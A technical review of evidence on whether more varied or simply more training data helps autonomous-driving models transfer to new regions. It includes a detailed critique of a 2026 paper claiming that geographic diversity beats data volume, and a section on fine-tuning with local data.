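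Even fleets that collect millions of clips have not passed that point for rare events. Suppose one clip in a thousand shows drivers reacting to an ambulance. A set of 63,000 clips from one region then has 63 useful examples, and S/N is 1.59. Doubling the set lowers the error by 0.79, while spreading the same 63,000 clips over two regions lowers it by 0.50. Deliberately collecting ambulance clips would cost less than either.

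Variety can even do harm if the added regions don't resemble the target region. Suppose half of the examples come from a region where drivers brake 3 metres earlier than in the target region. A model that can't tell the two apart will average them, which shifts its prediction by 1.5 metres and adds 2.25 to the squared error. The total is 3.75, against 2.00 for training on the target region alone. A model that can recognise the kind of region, from the images or a country label, can avoid most of this added error.

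### Studies that only add data

Researchers who study scaling train the same model design on increasingly large datasets and plot the error against dataset size, N. The error often follows a power law, E = βNᶜ with a negative c, so each doubling of the data cuts it by the same percentage. Many researchers add a constant, E = E∞ + βNᶜ, for the error that would remain with unlimited data of the same kind. The constant corresponds to T(1 + 1/k) in the illustration, but it also includes error from other sources, such as a model that is too small or drivers who are unpredictable.

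In an early study, *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained a driving policy on between 10,000 and 4 million recorded stretches of human driving, the largest set being about 30,000 hours. The average distance between the planned and recorded paths fell by about 12 per cent with each doubling of the data. At that rate, halving the error takes about 40 times as much data. When they ran the policy in closed loop on re-rendered scenes, its navigation and efficiency scores kept rising with more data, but its safety and comfort scores rose quickly at first and then slowed between 200,000 and 700,000 stretches.

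The open-loop score can mislead, which may explain part of the disagreement. *Making Progress Measurable* (KE:SAI, 2026) notes that a change of speed within the lane can produce a larger average error than swerving off the road. Over four seconds, a car that stays in its lane but drives 2 metres per second slower than the recorded driver has an average error of 4 metres, while a car that drifts steadily 3 metres sideways onto the pavement has an average error of 1.5 metres.

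*Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naumann, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the study that bears most directly on new places. The researchers trained a policy at NVIDIA on ten datasets, doubling in size from 16 to 8,192 hours, with recordings from more than ten countries. They tested it in areas separate from the training areas. They also kept the mix of road types, speeds, daylight and road surfaces the same at every size, so that only the amount of data would vary. The number of streets probably rose too, because each larger dataset contained the smaller one plus new drives.

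Doubling the training data from 4,096 to 8,192 hours reduced the policy's error at the end of a three-second plan from 0.936 to 0.912 metres, or by less than 3 per cent. From the fitted curve, Naumann and colleagues estimated that a further 1 per cent improvement would take about 4,000 more hours, 3 per cent about 29,000 and 5 per cent about 273,000. The curve levels off at about 93 per cent of the error at 8,192 hours, so unlimited data of the same kind would reduce the error by at most about 7 per cent. Even this may be optimistic, because the curves they fitted to smaller sets mostly underestimated how much data larger improvements would need.

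Part of the error floor that Naumann and colleagues found came from their small image network rather than from differences between regions. A policy with a larger image network needed only about 3,000 hours of data to match the error that the smaller one reached with 8,192 hours. In closed loop, the distance the car drove before leaving the road stopped improving at 256 hours, at around a kilometre, and larger planning networks didn't help. That test used two motorway scenes in a simulator, whose images differ from real footage. Naumann and colleagues give good evidence that more data has shrinking returns in new places, but none that more varied data would do better, because they never changed the number of countries while keeping the number of hours fixed.

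Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, found a similar plateau in policies that receive road users as tracked objects. A policy trained to imitate the drivers in Waymo's motion dataset improved little in closed loop after about 20,000 of the roughly 90,000 available scenes. To see what the policy had learned, they trained simple classifiers on its internal activity. With more scenes, the policy became better at disregarding distant vehicles, but it still detected the dangerous vehicle too late in near-collisions. Near-collisions are scarce in ordinary driving logs, so the number of useful examples for this skill may have stayed small even as the dataset grew.

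The closed-loop results of the largest study, *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), suggest the opposite. The study used 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's human safety drivers, 55 times as much as Naumann and colleagues' largest set. Its models predict how up to eight road users will move together over the next 11 seconds, which makes them object-level world models. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues trained 84 models with 0.9 to 118 million parameters at seven compute budgets to find the best split of each budget between model size and data. With ten times the compute, the best choice was a model about 4.3 times as large, trained on about 2.8 times as many examples.

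Waymo then briefly fine-tuned the models into driving policies and ran them in 30-second simulations. A run failed if the policy caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver. Failures fell steadily as pretraining compute rose. Waymo's policies receive boxes and a map, while Naumann and colleagues' policy has to interpret simulated camera images, which may explain why only the camera-based policy stopped improving. Model size and training length grew along with the data, so Waymo's experiment does not isolate the effect of data.

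Even at this scale, the prediction error began to level off towards a floor, and a curve with a constant term fitted much better than one without. Baniodeh and colleagues list several possible causes. Some of the future may be impossible to predict, training examples overlap (a new one starts every 1.5 seconds), and the model receives only part of what the sensors capture. They also suggest investigating the mix of places and driving difficulty. They did not test this with any of their 84 models, so the effect of variety has not yet been measured on the largest dataset in this literature.

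### When the training task decides whether data helps

More data can also stop helping because the model has too little to learn from each example. In *DriveVLA-W0*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2025) trained large policies that start from general vision-language models. Some learned only to output the recorded driver's path. Others also learned to predict camera images, with a world model as a training aid. The table gives the average error, in metres, of a three-second path for two designs, one that turns images into discrete codes and one that uses continuous features.

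| Policy | 70,000 frames | 700,000 frames | 70 million frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete codes, paths only | 2.85 | 1.54 | 1.48 |
| Discrete codes, paths and images | 2.75 | 1.60 | 1.06 |
| Continuous features, paths only | 3.15 | 1.42 | 1.11 |
| Continuous features, paths and images | 2.53 | 1.34 | 1.06 |

For the design with discrete codes, going from 700,000 to 70 million frames cut the error by only 4 per cent without image prediction, but by 34 per cent with it. The design with continuous features improved by just over a fifth either way, although image prediction lowered its collision rate by 16 per cent at the largest size. How much a hundredfold increase in data helps can therefore depend on the training task and the design. The test used 100 difficult scenarios from the company's own data, and the researchers didn't vary where the data came from.

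In another experiment, Li, Shang and colleagues trained policies on nuPlan and then on NAVSIM, which draws on the same recordings but favours difficult manoeuvres. The extra nuPlan data worsened the final scores of several policies that learned only paths, apparently because they had adjusted to its more routine driving, but policies that also predicted images improved. The worse scores resemble the shifted region in the illustration, where additional examples pull the average the wrong way, although here the mismatch was in manoeuvres rather than streets. These scores don't measure transfer to new places, because NAVSIM's training and test streets overlap, as Poh and colleagues found.

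### Changing the mixture while holding the total fixed

Zheng and colleagues also changed the mix of data in a dataset while keeping its size constant. They sorted 2 million stretches of driving into 23 types of situation and raised the share of two types that the policy did badly on.

When one type of situation, apparently a lane change towards a side road, went from 4,972 examples to 21,836, the policy's error in it fell by a third, from 0.788 to 0.529. If that type followed the study's overall curve, general collection would need about eight times as much data of every kind for the same gain. Another type, joining a motorway from a side road, went from 643 examples to 2,569, and its error fell by about a quarter. The study reports errors only for the types it increased, so it is unclear whether error rose for the types it trimmed, and by how much.

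This result is often cited as evidence that varied data helps, but it fits the rare-event case better. The policy needed more examples of a situation it had barely seen, and targeted collection supplied them cheaply. The result provides little evidence about regional variety.

Zheng and colleagues also removed two other scenario types from training and tested on them. With 50,000 stretches of driving, the policy did clearly worse on the missing types than on similar ones it had trained on. With 2 million, most of the gap closed. One missing type was steering around an obstacle on a motorway, and the policy had learned high-speed driving and slow obstacle avoidance separately from the larger set. More data can therefore help with an unfamiliar scenario when the policy only needs to combine things it has already learned. A roundabout with left-hand traffic is a harder case for a policy that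 has never seen traffic on the left.

The best controlled evidence on how the number of training places affects transfer comes from robot arms. In Lin, Hu and colleagues' *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), people demonstrated household tasks with a hand-held gripper in up to 32 environments, each with its own object. Policies trained on different subsets of this data then controlled a robot arm in eight new environments with new objects. The testers shuffled the order of the policies so they wouldn't know which one they were scoring.

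Lin and colleagues published the score for each combination of environments and demonstrations, so we can compare policies trained on nearly equal total numbers of demonstrations. The table compares them on a task in which the robot picks up a bottle, tips it over a mug and puts it on a coaster. Scores are out of 100, and a dash means the combination would need more demonstrations per environment than they collected.

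| Total demonstrations | 2 environments | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 230 | 16 | 59 | 69 | 64 | 58 |
| About 460 | – | 59 | 64 | 77 | 77 |
| About 910 | – | – | 63 | 77 | 84 |

With about 460 demonstrations, increasing the number of environments from 4 to 16 raised the score from 59 to 77. With eight environments, quadrupling the demonstrations did not raise the score, which went from 69 to 64 to 63. Both results match the illustration.

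The top row also shows a limit to variety. With only 230 demonstrations in total, the score peaked at 8 environments and fell to 58 at 32, where each environment supplied about seven demonstrations. In the other task that Lin and colleagues studied in detail, placing a computer mouse on its pad, the score fell from 82 at 16 environments to 70 at 32 with a similar total. Each score rests on 40 trials, so some of the drop may be chance, but it appears in both tasks. The formula cannot produce this drop because it assumes the model pools its examples perfectly, however few come from each environment. A real policy apparently needs enough demonstrations in each one. Lin and colleagues recommend about 50 per environment, beyond which more added little.

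The error fell with the number of environments roughly as a power law. By extrapolation, the study predicted that a score of 99 on the mouse task would need 1,191 environments, but it did not test this. The fit included no floor on the error, because six data points were too few to estimate one.

The study concerns policies for one robot and one task at a time, so it supports the reasoning about driving only by analogy. Varied data is also harder to collect for driving. In the study, four people moved from room to room and collected enough data for two further tasks in an afternoon, whereas collecting data in a new country requires vehicles, drivers and permits. A developer may therefore reasonably collect more hours of driving in its home country first, even if each foreign hour would improve the model more.

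### Cross-dataset tests from 2024

In *UniTraj*, Feng, Bahari and colleagues (2024) tested object-level models that predict the paths of other vehicles. They used nuScenes, Argoverse 2 and Waymo's motion dataset, which store maps and tracks in different formats, so they first converted them to one format, with trajectories of equal length and map points the same distance apart. Otherwise, a model might fail on another dataset because of its file conventions rather than its roads.

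Performance dropped substantially when a model moved from one dataset to another, and the size of the drop depended on the training dataset. A model trained on the combined datasets, with more than 2 million samples and 1,337 hours of data from 15 cities, took first place on the public nuScenes leaderboard without a change of design.

Feng and colleagues conclude that a dataset's diversity, as well as its size, affects how well models trained on it generalise. The drops support this, but the leaderboard result can't separate the effects of diversity and size, because combining datasets increased both. The combined training set also included nuScenes, so first place on that leaderboard shows that data from elsewhere can help a model in places it has trained on, but not that the model would work in a city it hasn't seen. nuScenes is also by far the smallest of the three datasets, and models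 trained on a small local dataset have the most to gain from any added data.

### A small policy against 80,000 hours

A November 2026 result seems to favor variety. In *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), KE:SAI released a driving policy with 68 million parameters that uses only a front camera and trains in under a day on one machine with eight GPUs. In AlpaSim, a closed-loop simulator built from reconstructed drives, it scored higher than NVIDIA's much larger Alpamayo 1 and its successor, Alpamayo 1.5. NVIDIA trained Alpamayo 1 on 80,000 hours of selected driving, about 44 times the roughly 1,800 hours KE:SAI used.

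Those 1,800 hours are varied. About 1,650 come from NVIDIA's public Physical AI dataset, which NVIDIA recorded in 25 countries and more than 2,500 cities, or roughly 40 minutes per city. Another 124 hours come from nuPlan, and 7 hours are training scenes for the simulator itself. But NVIDIA's private 80,000 hours are probably no less varied, since they probably come from the same fleet and cover at least as many places. The two sets therefore differ in N but have much the same k, so variety cannot explain why the smaller set won.

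KE:SAI's own experiments suggest that the training method matters. Driving policies tend to learn shortcuts. One is to keep the current speed, because the recorded driver usually did, so the policy brakes too late when the car ahead slows down. Another is to steer straight at the points that mark the planned route, even when a point lies off the road. KE:SAI trains in three stages to prevent this. The image network first learns to recognise the road and other vehicles. A planner then learns to drive from the image network's output and the current speed, without route points. In the last stage, KE:SAI freezes the image network and adds three route points, but drops each point with 91 per cent probability, so three-quarters of the examples have none. With the same computing budget, this worked better than supplying the points from the start.

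The planner also learns to choose one path where several are possible. A planner trained to minimise its average error can instead steer between two branches of a fork.

Other differences could have contributed. The 7 hours of simulator scenes were a small but highly relevant dataset, because they taught the policy what AlpaSim's reconstructed images look like. The simulator's scenes also come from NVIDIA's own recordings, as does most of the training data, so the test barely measures transfer to a new camera rig. KE:SAI cannot repeat its experiments on Alpamayo 1 because NVIDIA has not published the training data or recipe.

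The result does show that 1,800 hours were enough for a competitive policy, which fits the illustration, where S/N soon becomes negligible. Training with KE:SAI's recipe on 600 hours from 3 countries and on 600 hours from 20, then scoring both policies on scenes from countries in neither set, would test the effect of variety. The recipe is public and training takes a day, so the experiment would be easy to run.

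Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues go further in *Announcing OpenGigaflow* and use no recorded driving. Their agents learn by trial and error on maps from the CARLA simulator, alongside other agents that are also learning. The variety comes from the situations the agents create for one another. Without further training, the agents come close to the best published results on planning benchmarks. For policies, then, a good method can replace a lot of recorded data. It can replace less for a driving world model, which has to reproduce how a particular place looks and how people there drive, because self-play on invented maps contains neither.

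## A 2026 experiment that held dataset size fixed

One experiment on a driving world model kept the number of training examples fixed while changing where they came from. In the July 2026 paper *Geographic Diversity Beats Data Volume for Cross-Domain Generalization*, the independent researcher Santosh Jaiswal trained one model design on four training sets and concluded that geographic variety predicts transfer better than volume does. The experiment gives little support to this conclusion, though it may well be right, because the best-scoring training set contained data from the dataset Jaiswal tested on, and the models' scores may not be in the same units.

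### A model that forecasts encodings

Jaiswal's model is a latent predictor. Its input is the tracks of the recording car and the 20 nearest other road users at 50 moments over five seconds. Six values give each road user's position, velocity, heading and type at each moment. The model receives no images, lane maps or traffic-light data. It also doesn't receive the car's planned actions, so users can't steer it as they can GAIA-2.

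The model is a joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) with 38.7 million parameters. A context encoder turns the first 30 moments into a list of 512 numbers, from which a predictor predicts the encoding of the remaining 20. A target encoder computes the actual encoding of those 20 moments, and training reduces the difference between the two. The target encoder is a slowly updated copy of the context encoder. At each training step, each of its weights becomes 99.6 per cent of its old value plus 0.4 per cent of the context encoder's value. Without this lag, both encoders could drift towards giving every scene the same encoding, which would make prediction trivial.

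The surprise score of a scene is the average squared difference between the two encodings,

s = (1/d) ‖z_pred − z_target‖²,

where z_pred is the guess, z_target is the actual encoding and d is 512. For an invented encoding of only two numbers, a guess of (1.0, 0.5) and an actual encoding of (0.8, 0.9) give (0.04 + 0.16)/2 = 0.10.

Jaiswal originally devised the score to find difficult scenes in unlabelled recordings. In *Zero-Label Driving Scenario Complexity Detection via Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2026), a version with 1.3 million parameters gave higher scores to unprotected turns than to lane following, but it was a weak detector. Its average precision, which measures how well it ranked difficult scenes above easy ones, was 0.512, compared with 0.436 for a random order. An untrained network with random weights reached 0.489, so training accounted for less than a third of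 the improvement over chance.

### Results for the four training sets

For the transfer experiment, Jaiswal averaged the surprise score over 24,988 validation scenes from Argoverse 2's motion set. A lower score is meant to be better. The standard deviation measures how much this average varied between training runs with different random seeds.

| Training set | Scenes | Average surprise | Standard deviation | Runs |
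|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuPlan only | 63,000 | 0.273 | 0.008 | 3 |
| Random mix of both datasets | 63,000 | 0.228 | 0.015 | 3 |
| Argoverse 2 only | 200,000 | 0.264 | – | 1 |
| Everything | 263,000 | 0.236 | 0.009 | 3 |

The mix scored 16.5 per cent lower than nuPlan alone at the same size. With three runs each, that gap is unlikely to be chance, and Jaiswal reports p below 0.05. The mix also scored 14 per cent lower than Argoverse 2 alone, which had three times as many scenes. Jaiswal takes the first result as evidence that variety helps, and the second as evidence that volume can't make up for a lack of it.

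The mix is a random sample of the full collection, so both have the same proportions of each dataset, but the full collection has four times as many scenes. Comparing them is the study's cleanest test of data volume. The full collection scored slightly worse, though the difference is within the spread between runs.

That result would be odd if the score measured how well a model predicts traffic. Feng and colleagues found that a path-prediction model's error kept falling as they raised the share of their combined data they trained on from 20 to 100 per cent. Wilson and colleagues trained a model to forecast lidar scans in Argoverse 2, and increasing the number of recordings from 4,000 to 16,000 cut the distance between predicted and real points from 18.2 to 14.0. Either the extra scenes didn't improve Jaiswal's model or the score didn't capture the improvement.

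### Three-quarters of the mix came from the test dataset

The combined pool holds 200,000 scenes from Argoverse 2 and 63,000 from nuPlan. A uniform random sample of 63,000 would contain about 48,000 Argoverse 2 scenes and 15,000 nuPlan scenes. Wilson and colleagues split the motion set at random, so the validation scenes come from the same cities as the training scenes, and probably often from the same streets.

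Only the nuPlan model was tested zero-shot. The 16.5 per cent gap is between that model, which had trained on no scenes from the test dataset, and one that had trained on about 48,000 of them, so it mostly measures the benefit of local data. Variety may also have contributed, but the experiment cannot show this because it did not include a model trained only on 63,000 Argoverse 2 scenes. If such a model had also scored 0.228, the nuPlan scenes in the mix would have added nothing.

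The case for variety therefore depends on the model trained on 200,000 Argoverse 2 scenes, which had local data and still did worse than the model trained on the mix. Jaiswal trained it once. After about 30 passes through the data, its training and validation losses began to rise, and the reported score comes from the best version saved before then. Jaiswal didn't tune the learning rate, expects that a lower rate would have been more stable, and calls the result a reference point rather than a robust finding. Even so, the paper's abstract and conclusion both rely on it. A single run would be weak evidence even without the instability, because if runs on Argoverse 2 alone varied as much as runs on the mix, a gap this large would turn up by chance about one time in six.

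Feng and colleagues made much the same comparison for models that predict vehicles' paths. They measured every model's error as the distance between a vehicle's real position after six seconds and the closest of six predictions, plus a small penalty if the model gave that prediction a low probability. The table shows the errors of their smallest model, AutoBot, on Argoverse 2.

| Training data | Error on Argoverse 2 |
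|---|---|
| 30,000 samples from Argoverse 2 | 2.90 |
| The same, plus 30,000 each from nuScenes and Waymo | 2.80 |
| 180,000 samples from Argoverse 2 | 2.51 |
| The same, plus all of nuScenes and Waymo (2 million in total) | 2.54 |

For AutoBot, six times as much local data cut the error by 13 per cent, while adding two other datasets cut it by 3 per cent or not at all. Adding the other datasets cut the errors of two larger models by 4 and 11 per cent, compared with training on all of Argoverse 2 alone. Jaiswal's model is between those two in size, so outside data may have helped it too. But Feng and colleagues added outside data to the full local set, whereas in Jaiswal's mix about 15,000 nuPlan scenes would have had to be more useful than 152,000 Argoverse 2 scenes.

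### How many places each training set covers

Jaiswal counts nuPlan as one geography, Argoverse 2 as another and the mix as two. But nuPlan covers four cities in two countries, including Singapore, where traffic drives on the left. Karnchanachari and colleagues mention double parking in Boston, local customs for who goes first at left turns in Pittsburgh, and crowded pick-up points outside the casinos in Las Vegas.

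The differences within nuPlan are large enough to affect a model. Feng and colleagues trained AutoBot on 10,000 samples from one nuPlan city at a time and tested it in other cities, using the same error measure as before.

| Trained in | Tested in Pittsburgh | Tested in Boston | Tested in Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Boston | 4.1 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| Singapore | 4.9 | 3.5 | 2.1 |

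In Pittsburgh, a model trained on data from Singapore had twice the error of a model trained on local data. A model trained on data from Boston also did badly there, although both cities are in the United States and the same organisation collected the data.

Argoverse 2 also covers several cities. Jaiswal describes it as data from Miami and Austin, but the dataset's paper and Argoverse's *Overview* both list six cities. Jaiswal's scene counts match the full official training and validation sets, so the models almost certainly trained and tested on all six. Wilson and colleagues deliberately chose varied cities, and they point out that Miami has 15 times as many motorcycles and mopeds as Detroit in winter.

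The nuPlan data covers four cities, Argoverse 2 covers six and the mix covers nine, because Pittsburgh is in both datasets. Even the nuPlan model may therefore have been tested on some roads that were in its training data.

City counts also overstate variety if one city dominates. Poh and colleagues found that Las Vegas supplies 73.9 per cent of the original training scenes in the part of nuPlan used for the NAVSIMv1 benchmark. Jaiswal doesn't give the city shares for the 63,000 nuPlan scenes. If they are similar, nuPlan's four cities are equivalent to about 1.8 equally represented ones, calculated as one divided by the sum of the squared shares.

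The two datasets differ in more than geography. Each team tracked road users with its own sensors and software, and Wilson and colleagues chose Argoverse 2 scenes with unusual movements and crowded surroundings. A model trained on nuPlan may predict Argoverse 2 poorly because the tracks are noisier or the scenes busier, rather than because people drive differently in Miami.

Demmler, Häringer and colleagues (2025) observe in *Beyond Features* that Argoverse 2 concentrates on city centres, where vehicles reach only about 70 kilometres an hour. This doesn't fit Jaiswal's suggestion that the mix helps because nuPlan adds dense city junctions to Argoverse 2's motorway and suburban scenes.

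### Scores in different units

Each model's surprise score depends on the size of its own encodings, and training on different data can change that size. In the invented example, shrinking both encodings by 10 per cent gives (0.9, 0.45) and (0.72, 0.81), and the score falls by 19 per cent, from 0.10 to 0.081, although the guess is no better. Encodings 8.6 per cent smaller would account for the whole gap between the mix and nuPlan.

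A model could avoid this by normalising its encodings, or rescaling them to a standard size. Jaiswal's earlier paper describes normalising the inputs, dividing positions by 50 metres and velocities by 10 metres per second, but doesn't describe normalising the encodings. The July paper says that its model is larger but otherwise has the same architecture. The encodings can therefore probably shrink, though the published code could contain a normalising step that neither paper mentions.

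Jaiswal's own results show that the absolute score is a poor guide to how well a model predicts. The small model's average scores for different types of scene ranged from about 1.4 to 2.0, measured as the plain distance between the two encodings, which have 128 numbers each. Converted to the later formula, these scores are roughly 0.015 to 0.03, about a tenth of the later model's. Taken literally, a model trained on about 1,000 scenes predicted ten times better than one trained on 63,000. The small model had an easier test, since it was scored partly on its own training scenes, but the numbers in its encodings may also have been smaller.

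A fully collapsed model, which gives every scene the same encoding, would be useless but would get the best possible surprise score, zero, everywhere. When Jaiswal removed the lag between the two encoders, the encodings became almost identical for every scene, and the gap between the most and least surprising types of scene shrank from 0.602 to 0.014.

A milder version of this problem could favour the mix even if the encodings all had the same length. A model trained on both datasets may use part of its encoding to tell nuPlan scenes from Argoverse 2 scenes. It would then place the Argoverse 2 scenes closer together, so even a poor prediction within that cluster would have a small error. Dividing the score by the variance of the encodings across the test scenes would correct for this.

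Balestriero and LeCun also report in *LeJEPA* (2025) that the training losses of recent JEPA models correlate poorly with how well the models perform on later tasks. Their method adds a loss term that pushes the encodings towards a standard bell-shaped distribution, with the same spread in every direction. With the scale fixed in this way, the rank correlation between training loss and image classification accuracy was about 85 per cent.

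Even with a fixed scale, lower prediction error doesn't always mean better planning. In *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, Cheung and He (2026) continued training a model that already uses this term and saved a copy after each pass through the data. They tested it on simulated tasks such as pushing a block to a target. In the block task, the first pass reduced the prediction error by 32 per cent and raised planning success by 4.4 points. Over the next four passes the error kept falling, but it had no correlation with planning success (r = −0.010). In a navigation task, the error fell by 93 per cent but planning success didn't improve.

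The score is meant to detect difficult scenes, so it should be high for difficult scenes in any city. In the transfer experiment, Jaiswal instead treats a lower average as success and doesn't report whether the models still rank difficult Argoverse 2 scenes above easy ones. The mix model's scores are lower across the whole validation set, which could mean that it predicts better, but smaller encodings would also lower the scores.

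### What the results support

The experiment gives fair evidence that a model does better on a dataset when some of its training data comes from that dataset, even if the total amount of data stays the same. The gap between nuPlan and the mix is larger than the variation between runs, and it is in the same direction as Feng and colleagues' results, which are in real units. The size of the benefit is uncertain because local data could also have shrunk the encodings.

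The experiment doesn't show that variety matters more than volume in unseen places. Jaiswal acknowledges the unstable run, the use of surprise as a stand-in for performance on real tasks, and the lack of any test on images or lidar. Jaiswal also states that the mix includes Argoverse 2 training data, but doesn't treat this as a limit on the conclusion. The paper doesn't mention the scale of the encodings or the number of cities in each dataset.

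Jaiswal has published the code and the trained models, so some of the experiment's problems would be easy to fix. Anyone could measure the variance of each model's encodings on the validation scenes and rescale the scores. Training on 63,000 Argoverse 2 scenes at a learning rate that keeps the run stable would supply the missing comparison. Also testing all the models on held-out nuPlan scenes would show whether training on the mix gives better results on both datasets or only on the one that supplied most of its data.

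### A test that would settle the question

A proper test would hold out whole regions, vary the number of training regions while keeping dataset size fixed, and score every model on the same measure. The Argoverse 2 motion dataset is enough for a first version, because the scenes from its six cities share a format and were chosen the same way.

Researchers could train a separate model on each single city, each pair of cities and each group of five, always with the same total number of scenes, and test it only in cities it hadn't trained on. The smallest city limits the number of scenes, because a single city has to fill a whole training set. This gives 6 + 15 + 6 = 27 training sets, or 81 runs with three runs each. Repeating the design with a third as many scenes would bring the total to 162 runs, compared with Jaiswal's ten. A smaller model would reduce the computation needed, since Jaiswal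 trained the 1.3-million-parameter version on an Apple laptop chip.

The experiment would measure how much the error falls when the number of cities rises from one to five, and how much it falls when the number of scenes triples. The formula T(1 + 1/k) + S/N separates these two effects, so the experiment would also test whether the formula describes real traffic.

The training sets should have similar mixes of turns, speeds and crowded scenes, because otherwise a difference in manoeuvres could look like a difference between cities. In a comparison with 30,000 samples per dataset, Feng and colleagues found that models trained on Waymo's data transferred best. On nuScenes, a Waymo model had an error of 4.42 and an Argoverse 2 model had 4.67. Both datasets cover six American cities, so the number of cities doesn't explain the gap. They point out that Waymo's data has about twice the share of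 turns and more hard-to-predict movements.

For the common measure, Cheung and He offer a method. After training, they fit a separate decoder D that turns a model's encodings of real scenes into physical quantities such as positions. They then freeze the decoder and compute

E_repr = error of D(z_target),  E_pred = error of D(z_pred),  E_excess = E_pred − E_repr,

where each error compares the decoded values with the true ones. Shrinking a model's encodings no longer helps it, because its decoder is fitted to the smaller encodings. E_repr shows how much the encoding itself has lost, and E_excess shows how much the predictor adds.

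E_pred is a better basis for ranking models with different training data than E_excess, which Cheung and He recommend reporting. A collapsed model has an E_excess of zero because its predicted encoding matches the actual one, but its decoded positions are useless and its E_pred is high. Jaiswal's earlier model already includes a small network that decodes positions, so switching to E_pred would be a modest change.

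Raw errors in metres would still depend on the city, since fast traffic is harder to predict than slow traffic. It would help to compare them with the errors of a model trained in the test city and of a simple forecast in which every road user keeps its current speed and direction. In one of Cheung and He's three environments, the learned model did worse than the simple forecast, which the surprise score alone would not have shown.

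The test should also include a task, such as training a driving policy with the model, because a lower prediction error may not make the model more useful. The task would need many repetitions, because Cheung and He found that the success rate of one unchanged model varied between 58 and 84 per cent depending only on the random seed of the planning test.

In another experiment, Cheung and He kept the number of training examples fixed and raised the share drawn from thinly covered parts of the workspace from 27.1 to 43.6 per cent. Planning in those areas didn't measurably improve. Adding variety within a single simulated task is very different from adding cities, but the result shows that more variety can't be assumed to help.

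Demmler and colleagues have already used the same error measure across two countries, though without matching dataset sizes. They trained a path-prediction model on recordings from Stuttgart, from Sunnyvale in California, or from both. The error is the distance in metres between the real position after six seconds and the closest of six predicted positions.

| Trained on | Tested in Stuttgart | Tested in Sunnyvale |
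|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Stuttgart | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Sunnyvale | 1.78 | 0.71 |

The model trained in Stuttgart did as well in Sunnyvale as the model trained there, and training on both places lowered the error in Sunnyvale by 18 per cent. Demmler and colleagues conclude that a smaller dataset from a second country is enough to help. But the Stuttgart set was larger and balanced country and city roads better, and the combined set was larger still, so the gain in Sunnyvale could come from volume, variety or both. Cutting all three training sets to the size of the Sunnyvale set would have separated the two effects.

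Six cities are too few to show how the benefit changes over dozens of regions, and none of the six has left-hand traffic. For models that generate video, *CROWD* (2026), a collection of dashcam footage from 10,538 localities, would allow tests across a much wider range of places. One split keeps each locality on one side, and another does the same for each uploader's channel. A test of new places would need to separate both, because one channel's videos usually share a camera, and a single video can belong to several localities. *CROWD* also warns that its footage reflects who uploads videos, in which vehicles and at what times of day, so a gap between two countries may have little to do with how people drive there.

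## Adapting with a small amount of local data

Data from other cities, however many, leaves out whatever is particular to London. In the braking example, unlimited data from other regions still left an expected squared error of 1, which only local examples could lower. The Boston company can add those examples by fine-tuning its model on a small set of London recordings.

### What the first local examples add

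A local dataset that is too small to train a model by itself can still improve one that has trained elsewhere. Let V be the expected squared error of the existing model in the new region, S the variance of individual drivers around their region's average, and n the number of local examples. The best combination weights the model's prediction and the local average by their reliability, which gives

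expected squared error = 1 / (1/V + n/S).

The table uses S = 100 and V = 1.10, the error after training on 63,000 examples from ten regions.

| Local examples (n) | Error with local data only | Error with ten regions and local data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.10 |
| 10 | 10.00 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

Ten local examples hardly help, but a hundred halve the error. With a thousand, pretraining makes little difference. Pretraining also helped most when local data was scarce for the lidar model that Liu and colleagues moved from nuScenes to KITTI-360.

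Developers control these weights only indirectly, through the number of training steps and the learning rate, which determines how far each step moves the model. Too little fine-tuning leaves the model driving as if in Boston, and too much fits it to the quirks of a few London recordings. *GHOST* (2026) describes adapting a driving model to an electric scooter with 40 minutes of video from a university campus, using a very low learning rate. The fine-tuned model still proposed several paths where more than one was possible, while a model trained from scratch on the same video tended to propose only one.

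*PhaseShift* (2026) tests fine-tuning on models that forecast movement at signalled intersections. The models were pretrained on about 400,000 samples from other intersections, then fine-tuned on 1,000 samples from each of five new sites. For forecasts ten seconds ahead, they had a lower average error at all five sites than local models trained on 100,000 samples each, with a median reduction of 38 per cent. For two-second forecasts, they did worse than the local models at three sites.

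Fine-tuning didn't always improve on the pretrained model. At ten seconds, it helped at three sites, made almost no difference at a fourth, and raised the average error from 0.88 to 1.13 at the fifth. The error rose there even though the researchers had used separate local data to choose which version of each model to keep. They also didn't train a model on the 1,000 local samples alone, so their results don't show how much the pretraining contributed.

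### What fine-tuning can undo

Fine-tuning on London data reduces the model's errors in London, but it changes weights that the model also uses in Boston, and nothing in the procedure penalises worse results there. Researchers call the resulting drop in performance catastrophic forgetting. In *H2C* (2025), a path-prediction model learned three tasks in turn without protection against forgetting. Its miss rate on the first task (the share of forecasts that end too far from the real position) rose from 21.6 per cent to 28.5 per cent after the second task and 50.4 per cent after the third.

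Fine-tuning can also erode the general knowledge that is the reason for starting from a pretrained model. In *The Blind Spot of Adaptation*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from 180,000 scenes and found this loss in vision-language models fine-tuned on driving data. A simulator built on a general video model could lose its knowledge of snow or crowds in the same way.

*ContinualDrive* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) updated two driving policies on seven groups of nuPlan scenes, one group after another, and compared them with the originals. The table shows closed-loop scores for one policy, Diffusion Planner, which scored 0.823 before the updates. Higher scores are better. Adapter methods such as LoRA train only small parts added to the model. Replay mixes stored examples into the training data, here 512 from each finished group.

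| Update method | Most damaging group last | Most damaging group first |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 0.538 | 0.679 |
| Adapters | 0.318 | 0.776 |
| Adapters with replay | 0.828 | 0.786 |

One group of scenes caused most of the damage to the adapter version. The policy lost more than half its score when that group came last in training, but when it came first, later updates repaired most of the loss. Replay prevented the collapse with little downside, but it needs old examples, so a company that buys a trained model without its data can't use this method.

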